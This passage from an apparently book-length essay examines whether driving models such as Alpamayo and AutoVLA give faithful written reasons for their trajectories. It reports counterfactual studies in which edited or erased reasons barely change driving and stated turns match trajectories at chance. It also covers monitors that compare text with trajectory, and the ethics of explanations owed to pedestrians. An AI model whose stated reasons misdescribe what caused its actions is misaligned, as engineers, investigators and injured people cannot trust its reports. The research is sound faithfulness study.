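A concept layer can only output concepts from its list, but a driving system that contains a language model can output a full sentence, such as "Slowing for the pedestrian on the crossing", along with its trajectory. Goodall hoped for explanations of this kind in the last phase of his proposal. Engineers call such a system a vision-language-action model, because it takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. Its sentences are much easier to read than a heat map. But a network that has learned to write plausible sentences about driving can produce one for almost any manoeuvre, regardless of what caused the car to make it.

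BDD-X (2018) was a small dataset of driving explanations written by people. Wayve's LINGO models later produced driving commentary in English, and Waymo's EMMA (2024) used a large multimodal model to interpret scenes and predict trajectories.

### Three ways to connect a sentence to a trajectory

Some systems produce the explanation after the choice. Hosseini Azad and colleagues' network first scores the possible actions, then passes the scores to the module that picks the reason. The researchers argue that a system needs to know which decision it is explaining. But a reason picked afterwards cannot have influenced the action, though it may still be correct, just as a passenger can often tell why the driver braked.

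Other systems produce text and a trajectory in parallel from the same internal numbers. A pedestrian who changes those numbers may change both outputs, so the two can agree even though neither depends on the other. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), such text may explain an action after the fact without determining it. The plain-language answers that Tesla's engineers can get from their network are no better evidence of what caused an action, since the car drives without them.

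In a third design, the model writes the sentence first and then uses it to compute the trajectory:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

Here *x* is the scene (including the camera images and the car's recent motion), *c* is the sentence and *a* is the trajectory. The sentence can now affect the driving. But the trajectory also depends directly on *x*, so the model may have learned to drive from the images and give the sentence little or no weight.

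### How Alpamayo learns to give reasons

The chipmaker NVIDIA uses this third design in Alpamayo, a family of driving models whose weights anyone can download. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes the latest version, released in August, which has about 34 billion weights. Most are in a vision-language model that writes a "chain of causation", a short text linking a driving decision to its causes. A smaller network, the action expert, then starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of Alpamayo's action expert can access the larger model's internal numbers for both the images and the text.

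NVIDIA trained the latest version on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million of these texts. The technical report on the first version, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), explains how annotators write them. The annotator, either a person or a language model, watches a clip of human driving and chooses at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of 15. The annotator may name only causes that were visible in the two seconds before the decision, because some earlier datasets explained manoeuvres by events that had not happened yet. The six seconds after the decision show what the car did.

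Each text is an observer's explanation of a driver's choice, written without asking the driver. Alpamayo learns to write what such an observer would write.

Reinforcement learning then uses three rewards. Another AI model grades each sentence from 0 to 5 by how well it matches the reference text. A program checks whether the trajectory matches the stated manoeuvre in both speed and steering, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The third reward favours trajectories that are smooth, avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training improved reasoning quality by 45 per cent and consistency between reasoning and action by 37 per cent.

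Neither number measures faithfulness. Suppose the model brakes because of a shadow while a pedestrian is stepping into the road, and the reference text names the pedestrian. The grader would give full marks to "braking for the pedestrian" and mark down the true explanation, "braking for the shadow." The consistency check would accept both, since the car did brake.

NVIDIA nevertheless makes strong claims for the text. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA (2026) promises "the interpretability needed for safety validation and regulatory collaboration", and in its developer guide it writes that the text helps engineers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* adds that a car that can justify a swerve is easier to certify, audit and defend. That may be so, but a convincing justification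 would help the company's defence even if it were unrelated to the real cause of the swerve.

Published reasoning scores are not enough to establish whether a car's account of its reasons can be believed. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scores 0.502 on NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark, higher than Alpamayo 2 Super (0.433) and its predecessor (0.414). A model can evidently do well on this benchmark without producing the trajectory that its text is supposed to explain.

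In its labelling mode, Alpamayo 2 Super receives a trajectory first and then writes a reason for it. If a recording lacks the car's future path, NVIDIA's sample code has the model generate one and then explain it as though someone had driven it. These explanations have the same form as those written before a trajectory, so a reader would need to know which mode produced them.

Alpamayo also runs in data centres rather than in cars, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), which describes it as a teacher that developers use to train smaller models for vehicles. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such models around late 2026 or early 2027. If one of these cars crashed and engineers asked Alpamayo why, the answer would describe how Alpamayo interpreted the scene, but the smaller model driving the car might have chosen differently.

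### Changing the sentence

If a car's trajectory depends on the reasoning its model writes, changing that text should change the trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They edited the text each model wrote, then computed a new trajectory from the same images. Some edits changed the decision stated in the text, for example from moving left to moving right. Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless dots.

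A trajectory might shift merely because the wording is different, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here *D* is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories, *a_T* is the trajectory after edit *T*, and *a_self* is the trajectory computed from the model's own text. If reversing the decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the change of meaning accounts for the remaining 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far each trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

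| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 m | 0.261 m | 0.037 m | 0.112 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.178 m | −0.018 m | 0.107 m | 0.022 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 m | 0.483 m | 0.101 m | 0.070 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.639 m | 0.600 m | 0.475 m | 3.28 m |

The ORION figures come from 799 scenes in one dataset and the others from 349 driving events in another.

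AutoVLA and ORION are affected more by whether there is text than by what it means. This is unsurprising for ORION, because its planner receives a summary from the language model rather than the written text. Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to meaning. Changing the decision stated in its text moved its trajectory, in all three cases, by 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. But deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so on average Alpamayo 1.5 drives much the same with its own sentence as with none.

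Camera blanking is a convenient scale, but it doesn't show how far changing the text should have moved the trajectory. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, whereas if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops after 25 metres. If the text fully controlled the car, changing "stop" to "proceed" would therefore move the end of the trajectory by 39 metres. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end by only 2.1 metres on average, though that average includes small sideways moves, for which a metre might be the full effect. The experiment shows that the text has limited influence, but not how much of the expected change was missing.

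A safe car should not obey every sentence in its own explanation. In one of their edits, Manalu and colleagues replace an instruction to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path is clear. If the car drove on, that would show that its text controls its actions, but the car would hit the pedestrian. Making the trajectory depend more on the text would make the explanation more faithful but mistakes in the text more dangerous.

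### Left in the text, right on the road

Researchers can also compare a model's unedited sentence with its trajectory. Manalu and colleagues checked whether the trajectory ended on the stated side when the sentence included a plan to go left or right. It did in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about as often as expected by chance. For AutoVLA, it did in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other.

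AutoVLA's text and trajectory usually agree, although changing the text's meaning hardly changes the trajectory. They probably agree because both follow from the same inputs, such as the driving instruction. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the text influences the driving, though a passenger who saw it every day would naturally come to trust the text as the car's reasons.

The test may be too harsh on Alpamayo, because its sentences can describe small moves within a lane. If the road bends right, a car that moves half a metre left to pass a truck can still end up to the right of where it was heading. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions, where this problem rarely occurs. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane would be a fairer test.

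Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a training method that rewards consistency. Manalu and colleagues state that the Alpamayo-R1 weights they tested had not gone through reinforcement learning. But the newer model had been trained this way, as NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) confirms, and it did no better. One possible reason is that the trajectory rewarded in training may differ from the one the car would follow. *Alpamayo-R1* describes rewarding a trajectory that the language model writes as a series of symbols, while the action expert produces the trajectory for the car.

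### Removing the pedestrian

The tests so far do not show whether the text itself depends on the camera images. One check is to blank the images. If the model still writes that a pedestrian is crossing, it must be relying on patterns learned in training or on its other inputs. DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark of driving questions, tested vision-language models with degraded and missing images and found that they often still gave plausible answers. Driving plans can also depend little on the images. Manalu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without various inputs. Planning could remain good without images or written reasoning, but got worse without the background information that the models received as text.

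A more precise test removes only the object that the sentence names. Manalu and colleagues ran this test on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They used image-editing software to erase 425 objects from the frames, along with their shadows and reflections, and discarded edits that left visible traces, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. The models then wrote new text and computed new trajectories.

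The new text consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, which is good evidence that these sentences depend on the images. The trajectories did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text first cited a stopped truck as the reason for moving right. After the edit, it cited a vehicle entering from the right as the reason for moving left, but the trajectory stayed about the same. At most one of those sentences can describe the direction the car took. The study doesn't count such cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

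Suppose a car slows from 50 to 20 km/h, and its screen shows "Slowing for the pedestrian on the crossing". Engineers erase the pedestrian from the recording and run the model again, and it still slows the car to 20 km/h.

This refutes the claim that the car slowed only because of her, much as taking away the traffic cone ruled out the cone in Motional's test. Anyone who inferred from the sentence that the car would keep its speed at an empty crossing would be wrong. But the car may still have responded to her, because the crossing and the pedestrian could each have been enough to make it slow down. To find out, the engineers also have to erase the crossing:

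| What the cameras show | Lowest speed if either is enough | Lowest speed if only the crossing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and crossing | 20 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Crossing only | 20 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Pedestrian only | 20 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Neither | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |

Only the run with a pedestrian and no crossing distinguishes the two possibilities. If the car slows to 20, its explanation was true but incomplete. If it stays at 50, the explanation was false, and a person who steps out between junctions is in serious danger.

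The engineers also have to rule out the car's own motion as the cause. The model receives the car's recent speed as an input, and Manalu and colleagues left that input unchanged when they erased objects. If the recording starts after the car has begun to brake, the model may simply keep braking, so the test should start earlier. The action expert's random starting numbers can also change the trajectory, so both runs should use the same ones.

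If the car had instead kept its speed after the engineers removed the pedestrian from the images, she would have been a cause of the slowing. The car's explanation might still have had no effect, because the images could have produced the explanation and the braking separately. To test whether the explanation affected the braking, the engineers would have to leave the pedestrian in the images and change the explanation.

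### Testing a moral reason

Suppose the car's screen shows "Waiting behind the cyclist because her safety matters more than the delay". Engineers can check whether the car is waiting and whether it would still wait if they removed the cyclist from the scene. But they can't tell from a single scene whether the car gives her safety more weight than the passengers' time.

If the car weighs danger against delay, its choices should follow a pattern across many scenes. It should be more willing to pass when a kerb separates it from the cyclist, because she is in less danger. When passing is dangerous, it should keep waiting even if the delay grows from 5 seconds to 30. An auditor could vary the danger and the delay independently, much as in the paired scenes with the wall and the bystander. If the car always passed after 8 seconds, however dangerous that was, the sentence would misdescribe its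 policy.

If the car passed this test, its behaviour would fit the stated reason but might fit other reasons equally well. A network that had copied drivers who wait because they fear scratching their paint might behave the same way.

Engineers could test whether the moral words affect the driving by keeping the stated manoeuvre and changing only the reason, for example to "Waiting behind the cyclist because a collision would damage the car". If the trajectory stayed the same across many scenes, the stated concern for the cyclist's safety would have no effect on the driving. Manalu and colleagues did not try this, since all their changes of meaning also changed the manoeuvre. Even if the trajectory changed, the model might only have learned that drivers leave more room in clips whose text mentions safety.

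Alpamayo's annotation scheme includes little that it could use to give moral reasons. The 15 decisions in *Alpamayo-R1* include yielding and moving over to leave more space around a hazard, and the listed causes include cyclists and pedestrians. But no category records that giving one person more space brought the car closer to another. If someone asked Alpamayo 2 Super why it had put a cyclist at risk to save time, it could write a moral argument, but it would probably draw on the general text its language model had learned from. The argument might justify the choice well without explaining why the car made it.

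### What imperfect text is good for

An engineer can use a car's explanations as hypotheses even if they are often wrong, as Motional's engineers could with CW-Net's labels. Evidence from erased objects suggests the explanations are a reasonable guide to what a model has picked up from the images, so it would be worth investigating if they repeatedly failed to mention a cyclist in plain view. Like a missing concept label, the omission would not prove that the planner had ignored the cyclist.

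The text can also help with supervision while the car is moving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies software that compares the text with the trajectory. If the text describes stopping but the trajectory keeps the car at the same speed, the software can raise an alarm without knowing which output is wrong. The software first has to translate between the text and the trajectory, because a phrase such as "around the truck" refers to the scene, while a trajectory is a list of coordinates.

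The alarm's usefulness depends on the model. Going by the left and right statements in Manalu and colleagues' experiments, it would sound in 15 of 202 cases for AutoVLA and 84 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5. A safety driver would soon ignore an alarm that sounded more than half the time. The alarm could also stay silent when the model was wrong. If the model overlooked a cyclist, for example, the text and the trajectory could still agree on driving straight ahead.

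Training a model on reasons may also improve its driving, whether or not anyone reads them. *Alpamayo-R1* compares models on difficult scenes by measuring how far the best of six proposed trajectories was from the human driver's. The average error was 0.994 metres for a model trained only on trajectories, 0.928 for one that also learned to name its manoeuvres, and 0.868 for one that learned to give causes as well. Naming the manoeuvre and adding the cause each brought about half of the improvement. This supports NVIDIA's case for training on such text, but the text can improve training without accurately recording how the model makes later decisions.

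Developers can try to train for faithfulness directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios with a reward from a critic, a separate model that scores how faithful the planner's text is. The planner may simply learn to write whatever the critic scores highly, so developers would have to check it with tests that don't involve the critic, such as editing the text or erasing an object. For an outsider to repeat those tests on a disputed decision, the company would have to keep the camera frames, the car's recent motion, the exact software version and the random starting numbers, along with the car's stated reason.

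## What explanation are passengers and pedestrians owed?

The law may force a company to share the recordings and software behind a disputed decision, and passengers and pedestrians may also have a moral claim to an explanation. Their claims have different grounds because the pedestrian, unlike the passenger, did not choose to encounter the car.

### Consent and imposed risk

The passenger's claim rests on consent:

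1. Riding in the car exposes her to a risk of injury, and the company knows far more about that risk than she does.
2. The company may expose an adult to such a risk only if she agrees to it.
3. Her agreement counts only if she knows the facts that could reasonably change her mind.
4. Those facts include how often the car crashes and how it treats its occupants when somebody has to bear a risk.

If all four are true, the company owes her these facts before she gets in.

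Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute, because airline passengers board without asking how the autopilot works and nobody thinks the airline has wronged them. But pilots rarely have to weigh their passengers' safety against a stranger's, while a self-driving car has to do so constantly. Suppose a company's cars will expose the passenger to a 2 per cent risk of serious injury to spare a pedestrian a 5 per cent risk of the same injury. Some people would ride on those terms and others would take the bus, but they could all decide without knowing anything about the network's weights.

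The pedestrian's claim can't rest on consent, because nobody asked her:

1. The car exposes people on the street to a risk of serious injury. They have not agreed to it, they can't avoid it without staying indoors, and they get nothing from the ride.
2. Anyone who imposes such a risk on other people must be able to justify it to them.
3. A justification is worth little to people who can't find out what the car's policy is or whether the car followed it.
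4. The company chose the policy, or chose the recordings from which the network learned it, and it holds the evidence.

The company therefore owes pedestrians a justification of its policy, and an injured pedestrian an account of what happened to her. Passengers can't waive either obligation, because they can accept risks only for themselves.

Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent. A common defence is that the risks are mutual, because most people who walk also drive, ride in cars or eat food that lorries deliver. This defence is weaker for children and for anyone who will never use a robotaxi. A better defence is that robotaxis make even pedestrians who never ride in them safer, if the cars replace more dangerous drivers.

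That gain is a good reason to allow the fleet, but it does not determine how the fleet should divide the remaining risk. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 pedestrians and 100 car occupants a year. Robotaxis would cut this to 20 pedestrians and 5 occupants under one policy, or to 12 pedestrians and 13 occupants under another. Both policies result in 25 injuries and make pedestrians much safer than before, but if the company chooses the first, pedestrians can still ask why it chose the one that injures more of them.

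### What the company could tell them

| Information | Example | How someone could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The general policy, before the ride | How much room the car leaves cyclists | Driving tests and crash records |
| What the car is doing now | "Stopping" or "about to pull out" | The planned trajectory |
| Why it acted in one event | Why it braked late for this person | Rerunning the network on altered recordings, and sometimes examining its internals |
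| Who answers for it | Which company investigates and pays | Contracts and law |

People can learn a car's general policy without looking inside its network. A company can promise that its cars will leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of space, and anyone with a measuring device can check. Comparing how the car behaves in paired scenes can show roughly how it trades a passenger's risk against a bystander's, though the company should say which situations it tested.

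Information about the present moment matters most to whoever has to act on it. Tomov describes a passenger whose car halts on a clear road, and who wonders whether it detected a hazard she can't see or has malfunctioned. In a robotaxi she can only wait. The person supervising a Level 2 car may have to take over within a second or two, so she has a stronger claim to know. A pedestrian at the kerb needs to know whether the car will stop, and showing her the planned trajectory is enough. Adding "because of the pedestrian" to the display introduces a claim about causes, which is much harder to verify.

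To explain a single event, investigators need access to the network, but they may not need to interpret it. They can erase the pedestrian from the recording and rerun the software to see whether the car behaves differently. To find out whether the network failed to detect her or gave too little priority to her safety, they have to examine its internals. The methods for doing this are still weak, so a company may owe an explanation that it can't give.

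A company can accept responsibility for a network that nobody understands. In *Explainability*, their guidance on automated vehicles, Omeiza and Kunze connect accountability with being called "to account" to someone, and identifying who must answer requires no knowledge of the software. But if the company can only pay the injured person and can't explain what went wrong, the same fault may harm another pedestrian.

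### A safe fleet and an injured pedestrian

Suppose a driverless car hits a woman at a crossing after dark and breaks her leg. She asks why it did not stop. The company replies that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

Waymo has published figures that would support such a reply. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The researchers work for Waymo, though a peer-reviewed scientific journal published the study. Waymo has since passed 200 million miles and changed its software, so the estimate describes an earlier version.

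Some philosophers would accept a record like this in place of an explanation. Their best examples come from medicine, where patients did better with a tested drug that nobody could explain than with an operation based on a wrong theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Surgeons long removed more of the breast than necessary because of a plausible but mistaken theory of how cancer spreads, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

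A duty to explain could also lead to more deaths. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) cites a British House of Lords committee that would not allow AI to make decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain them. Taken literally, this would keep neural planners off the road. If the best explainable planner injured 30 pedestrians a year in a city where an opaque one would injure 10, requiring explanations would result in 20 more injuries a year.

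Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, reaches a similar position by arguing that explanations that satisfy people's reasons for wanting them are hard, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. A regulator could learn a lot from outcomes, for example by comparing injury rates for children and adults.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares opaque AI to a human specialist. Patients reasonably follow a doctor's advice without understanding her reasoning, and people leave their homes when a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, so other evidence of trustworthiness could replace it. The comparison only partly fits neural networks, because another doctor can question the first one's reasoning and find the mistake.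 No colleague can do this for a network, so trust in it has to depend more on a good record.

Some people who doubt the general demand for transparency would still apply it to self-driving cars. Ross reports that one of them, the philosopher Scott Robbins, would keep opaque AI out of "morally sensitive contexts", such as sentencing and medical diagnosis. He worries that decisions may rest on considerations that should play no part in them. A planner that steered towards people of one age group would be a clear example.

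The argument from reliability is strong for passengers. Like patients, they take the risk for their own benefit and can refuse it, and a low injury rate is most of what they need to know. The comparison with medicine fails for pedestrians because they are never offered a choice about the risk.

The company's reply to her also leaves out whether a human driver would have hit her, which she could reasonably want to know. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians and the driverless fleet injures 8. Those 8 might all be among the original 100, so the cars spared 92 people and harmed nobody new. Or the cars might have spared all 100 and injured 8 others whom a human driver would have avoided easily. The record is identical in both cases, so only an investigation of her own crash can establish whether her leg would have been broken if a human had been driving.

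Explaining individual crashes also helps keep a fleet reliable. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, point out that all vehicles with the same hardware or software share the same faults. Suppose a fault is fatal in a situation that arises once in 5 million miles. A human driver with a similar weakness who drives 12,500 miles a year would meet that situation once in 400 years, while a fleet that drives 2.5 million miles a week would meet it every two weeks. The company therefore has a reason to find the cause of this crash regardless of what it owes the woman, but it could find the cause without telling her.

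### How well human drivers explain themselves

A pedestrian hit by a human driver might hear only "I didn't see you". Zerilli and colleagues think it unfair to demand a fuller explanation from a machine. They support a right to explanation but object to the form that many proposals give it. Regulators who ask for an algorithm's inner workings are asking for something no human decision-maker has ever supplied.

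People often come up with reasons for their decisions afterwards, and those reasons may be wrong. Zerilli and colleagues cite a researcher's remark that human credit checkers rely heavily on whether they like the applicant in the first few seconds. Judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it. Judges and jurors both try to ignore prejudicial news reports and fail about equally. This evidence concerns officials with time to think. Drivers have much less time, so there is little reason to expect them to understand their own decisions better, though Zerilli and colleagues do not test this.

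Psychologists cited in The Psychologist also say that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. They conclude that holding algorithms to stricter standards than humans may harm the public when the algorithms are more accurate. The magazine agrees, provided someone first shows that the algorithm is more accurate.

Zerilli and colleagues take their standard for a good explanation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways to explain behaviour. These include the design stance, which explains how a thing's parts work together, and the intentional stance, which explains what it does by its beliefs and desires. For example, we might say Mary stays home on Saturday because she wants to save for a house, and people accept that explanation without a scan of her brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithms should work at the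 same level, for example by listing which factors counted most or what changes would have led to a different outcome.

The injured woman might then learn that the car would have stopped in time if her coat had been lighter in color. Someone could check this by rerunning the recording with a lighter coat, a test that isn't possible with a driver's excuse. But this explanation would be incomplete. It almost sounds as though she were at fault, and the company would still have to justify driving at that speed, in the dark, with software that has trouble detecting dark coats.

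A crash by a self-driving car also differs from a driver's split-second mistake because people made the relevant choices months earlier and applied them to every car. Zerilli and colleagues hold that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. By that principle, the planner of a large fleet should meet the standard for people who make rules for thousands of drivers, such as a traffic authority or the safety manager of a bus company. They have time to write down their reasons, and the public normally expects them to.

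Zerilli and colleagues also accept a stricter standard for machines when AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. A company that boasts of its safety record while citing their argument to avoid explaining a crash comes close to meeting their condition for that stricter standard.

### The case for asking more of machines

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply directly to Zerilli and colleagues in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The software that adjusted the plane's angle in flight relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor failed and sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down.

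From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation is accurate, but it would not have helped anyone prevent the next crash. Engineers needed to know that the design allowed one faulty sensor to bring down the aircraft. Günther and Kasirzadeh suspect that an explanation of the design is likewise needed whenever a technical detail makes a device malfunction.

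Günther and Kasirzadeh admit that human behavior sometimes needs a design explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout insults, the disorder explains the shouting better than any desire to insult would. But scientists can rarely trace a person's beliefs and intentions to the wiring of the brain, while engineers can at least inspect an algorithm's structure, and they can change it. Nobody designed the driver's brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people bear more responsibility for what their algorithms do than for what other people do, and should hold algorithms to a higher standard by default. People can relax that standard if it would only keep useful but opaque systems out of service.

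A footnote to their paper adds, without developing the point, that humans, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection. A company may want to protect its trade secrets, but it could show the software to an investigator in confidence, which is a much smaller sacrifice than opening a person's mind to inspection.

In the woman's case, a design explanation might be that the car relied only on cameras at night and that few training recordings showed people in dark clothes. She could use this to argue that the company should have added another kind of sensor or made the car drive more slowly after dark. Being told only that "the car didn't see you" would not help her make that argument. The company could have improved the car's ability to detect her before the crash, which is a good reason to expect more from it than from a driver, whose eyesight nobody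 could have improved.

Günther and Kasirzadeh have a further argument, which concerns networks that they call proper black boxes. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, each the colour of a pixel, that recognises dogs partly by computing

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

where each *x* is one of those inputs. No everyday belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. Under Dennett's rule, one may attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Changing one pixel may alter the answer for this photograph but not for the next, so a "belief" about the pixel predicts very little. They conclude that for such networks only design explanations remain.

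This argument helps the pedestrian less than the one about the aircraft. If the network that hit her is a proper black box, the company can describe its layers, training data and tests without identifying what in the street delayed the braking. Rerunning the recording with one thing changed can sometimes identify it, without attributing a belief to the network or explaining its design. Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that a reason in everyday words may be unavailable, but the company can offer her more than a diagram of the network.

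### General rules and a say in making them

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the claim a different basis. She starts from Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the state arrests and executes Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't adjust his behaviour to rules he doesn't know, contest a mistake, or influence the rules. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy. She argues that people subject to powerful institutions they can't avoid have a right to the explanations they need for self-advocacy, provided that the burden is tolerable.

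Her examples are courts, employers, lenders and welfare offices. A robotaxi company has no authority over pedestrians, so her argument doesn't apply to them directly. But pedestrians can't avoid the cars, and the company sets the rules for how the cars respond to them. If it sets those rules badly, a pedestrian may lose more than a rejected loan applicant does.

A pedestrian needs different information for each part of self-advocacy. To adjust her behaviour, she needs to know what the car generally does when someone steps off the kerb. To influence the company's policy, she needs to know what it is and why the company chose it. To hold the company to account after a car hits her, she needs to know whether the car followed the policy.

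Vredenburgh thinks it is usually enough for companies to explain the general rules behind their decisions and the reasons for those rules, with experts available free of charge to help. She does not require companies to reconstruct each decision, because that would cost too much and most people could not use the result. Her example is an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by assuming that people earn their annual income evenly through the year. Someone who earned everything in six months and claimed benefits in the other six would look like a cheat. People can recognise that this rule is wrong without knowing the details of a particular case.

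A pedestrian could contest a driving policy in the same way. If a company published a policy of driving past parked vans at 50 km/h, she could object, before anyone got hurt, that its cars can't stop in time for a child who runs out.

A learned planner, however, has no written rule to publish. Like Goodall, Vredenburgh suggests approximating it with explicit rules, which the company would check against the planner on new inputs. These rules might describe ordinary driving well, but even if they match the planner in 99 per cent of scenes, the crash may have happened in the other 1 per cent, where they are false. The company could tell the woman that its cars slow down for pedestrians at night, which they nearly always do, even though the crash happened on a night when one did not.

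Vredenburgh says that people don't usually need the reasons behind a particular decision to hold an institution to account, but an unexplained injury seems to be an exception. The general policy would let the woman judge whether the company was reckless, but she also wants to know whether the car followed the policy, and somebody has to investigate her crash to find that out. The free experts would be useful here too, since few people can rerun a neural network themselves.

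To find out what policy the public would want, Reed and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people in Britain about an urban self-driving bus and held two workshops. People put safety, legality and trust first and cost last. They broadly supported protecting all road users equally and never taking risks to save time or money.

These answers show what people care about, but they can't be used to set a planner's weights. Every moving vehicle takes some risk to save time, so the rule against doing so would prevent driving altogether. The answers also conflicted, since workshop participants strongly favoured always obeying the rules of the road, whereas survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to injuring someone. Reed and colleagues propose showing people simulated driving and asking which behaviour they accept. That would produce more usable answers, because people could respond to a particular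 gap or speed instead of a principle.

### What two bodies recommend

In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which contains 20 recommendations. The first, as Reed and colleagues summarise it, is that these vehicles should cause less harm than conventional driving. The group also asked developers to make algorithmic decisions less opaque, and it listed a duty to explain as one way to ensure accountability. It further recommended public participation, a clear division of obligations and fair compensation for crash victims.

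The group's advice addresses the pedestrian's claim better than a safety threshold alone would. The group recommends correcting inequalities in vulnerability among road users and handling dilemmas through principles for distributing risk. A company that followed this advice would have to justify how it divided the remaining injuries between occupants and pedestrians, even after total injuries had fallen. However, the group did not specify an acceptable division, and recommending that a network's decisions be explained does not make an opaque network explainable.

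IEEE 7001, a technical standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, lets assessors grade a system's transparency. It defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. An explanation unrelated to why the car braked would not meet this definition, even if it was fluent and passengers liked it.

The standard has separate scales for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. For users, the levels are roughly these:

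| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the system behaves, with examples |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what the system just did |
| 4 | An answer to what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user's needs |

A manufacturer can reach the first two levels without interpreting the network. From level 3 on, the explanations have to accurately describe the software in the car, which is hard to achieve with a neural planner. Level 4 is especially demanding because a reliable answer to "what would you do if a child ran out?" requires a prediction about a scene that may never have occurred. The system could run the planner on a simulation of the scene, but the answer would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

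The standard doesn't prescribe a level for every product. A regulator or a buyer has to decide which level to demand for each group, and that decision raises the moral question again. A robotaxi could score 4 for its passengers and 1 for bystanders and still have a valid assessment. Market pressure would favour that result, since passengers pay for the ride and can choose a competitor. The woman at the crossing has no manual, no training and no screen for asking questions. After the crash, she depends mostly on what the car recorded for the investigators and on whether they share it with her.

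## Which explanations help passengers and people on the street?

Researchers have tested explanations on drivers and passengers for more than a decade, mostly in simulators. An explanation can make a passenger feel better without teaching her anything true about the car, so a good result means little unless we know what the researchers measured.

Comfort is how at ease a person feels in the car, and trust is how willing they are to rely on it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the car actually is. Prediction is the ability to say what the car will do next.

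*TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the car is, rather than as much trust as possible. Suppose one car overlooks one pedestrian in 100,000 and another overlooks one in 100, but passengers rate their trust in both at 5 out of 10. If explanations raise both ratings to 7, passengers still can't tell the cars apart and rely on the dangerous one more than before. If explanations instead raise the good car's rating to 7 and lower the bad one's to 2, passengers are better off even though average trust has fallen. Motional's CW-Net helped calibrate trust when its display made a safety driver more careful around a cyclist whom the planner was ignoring.

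### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

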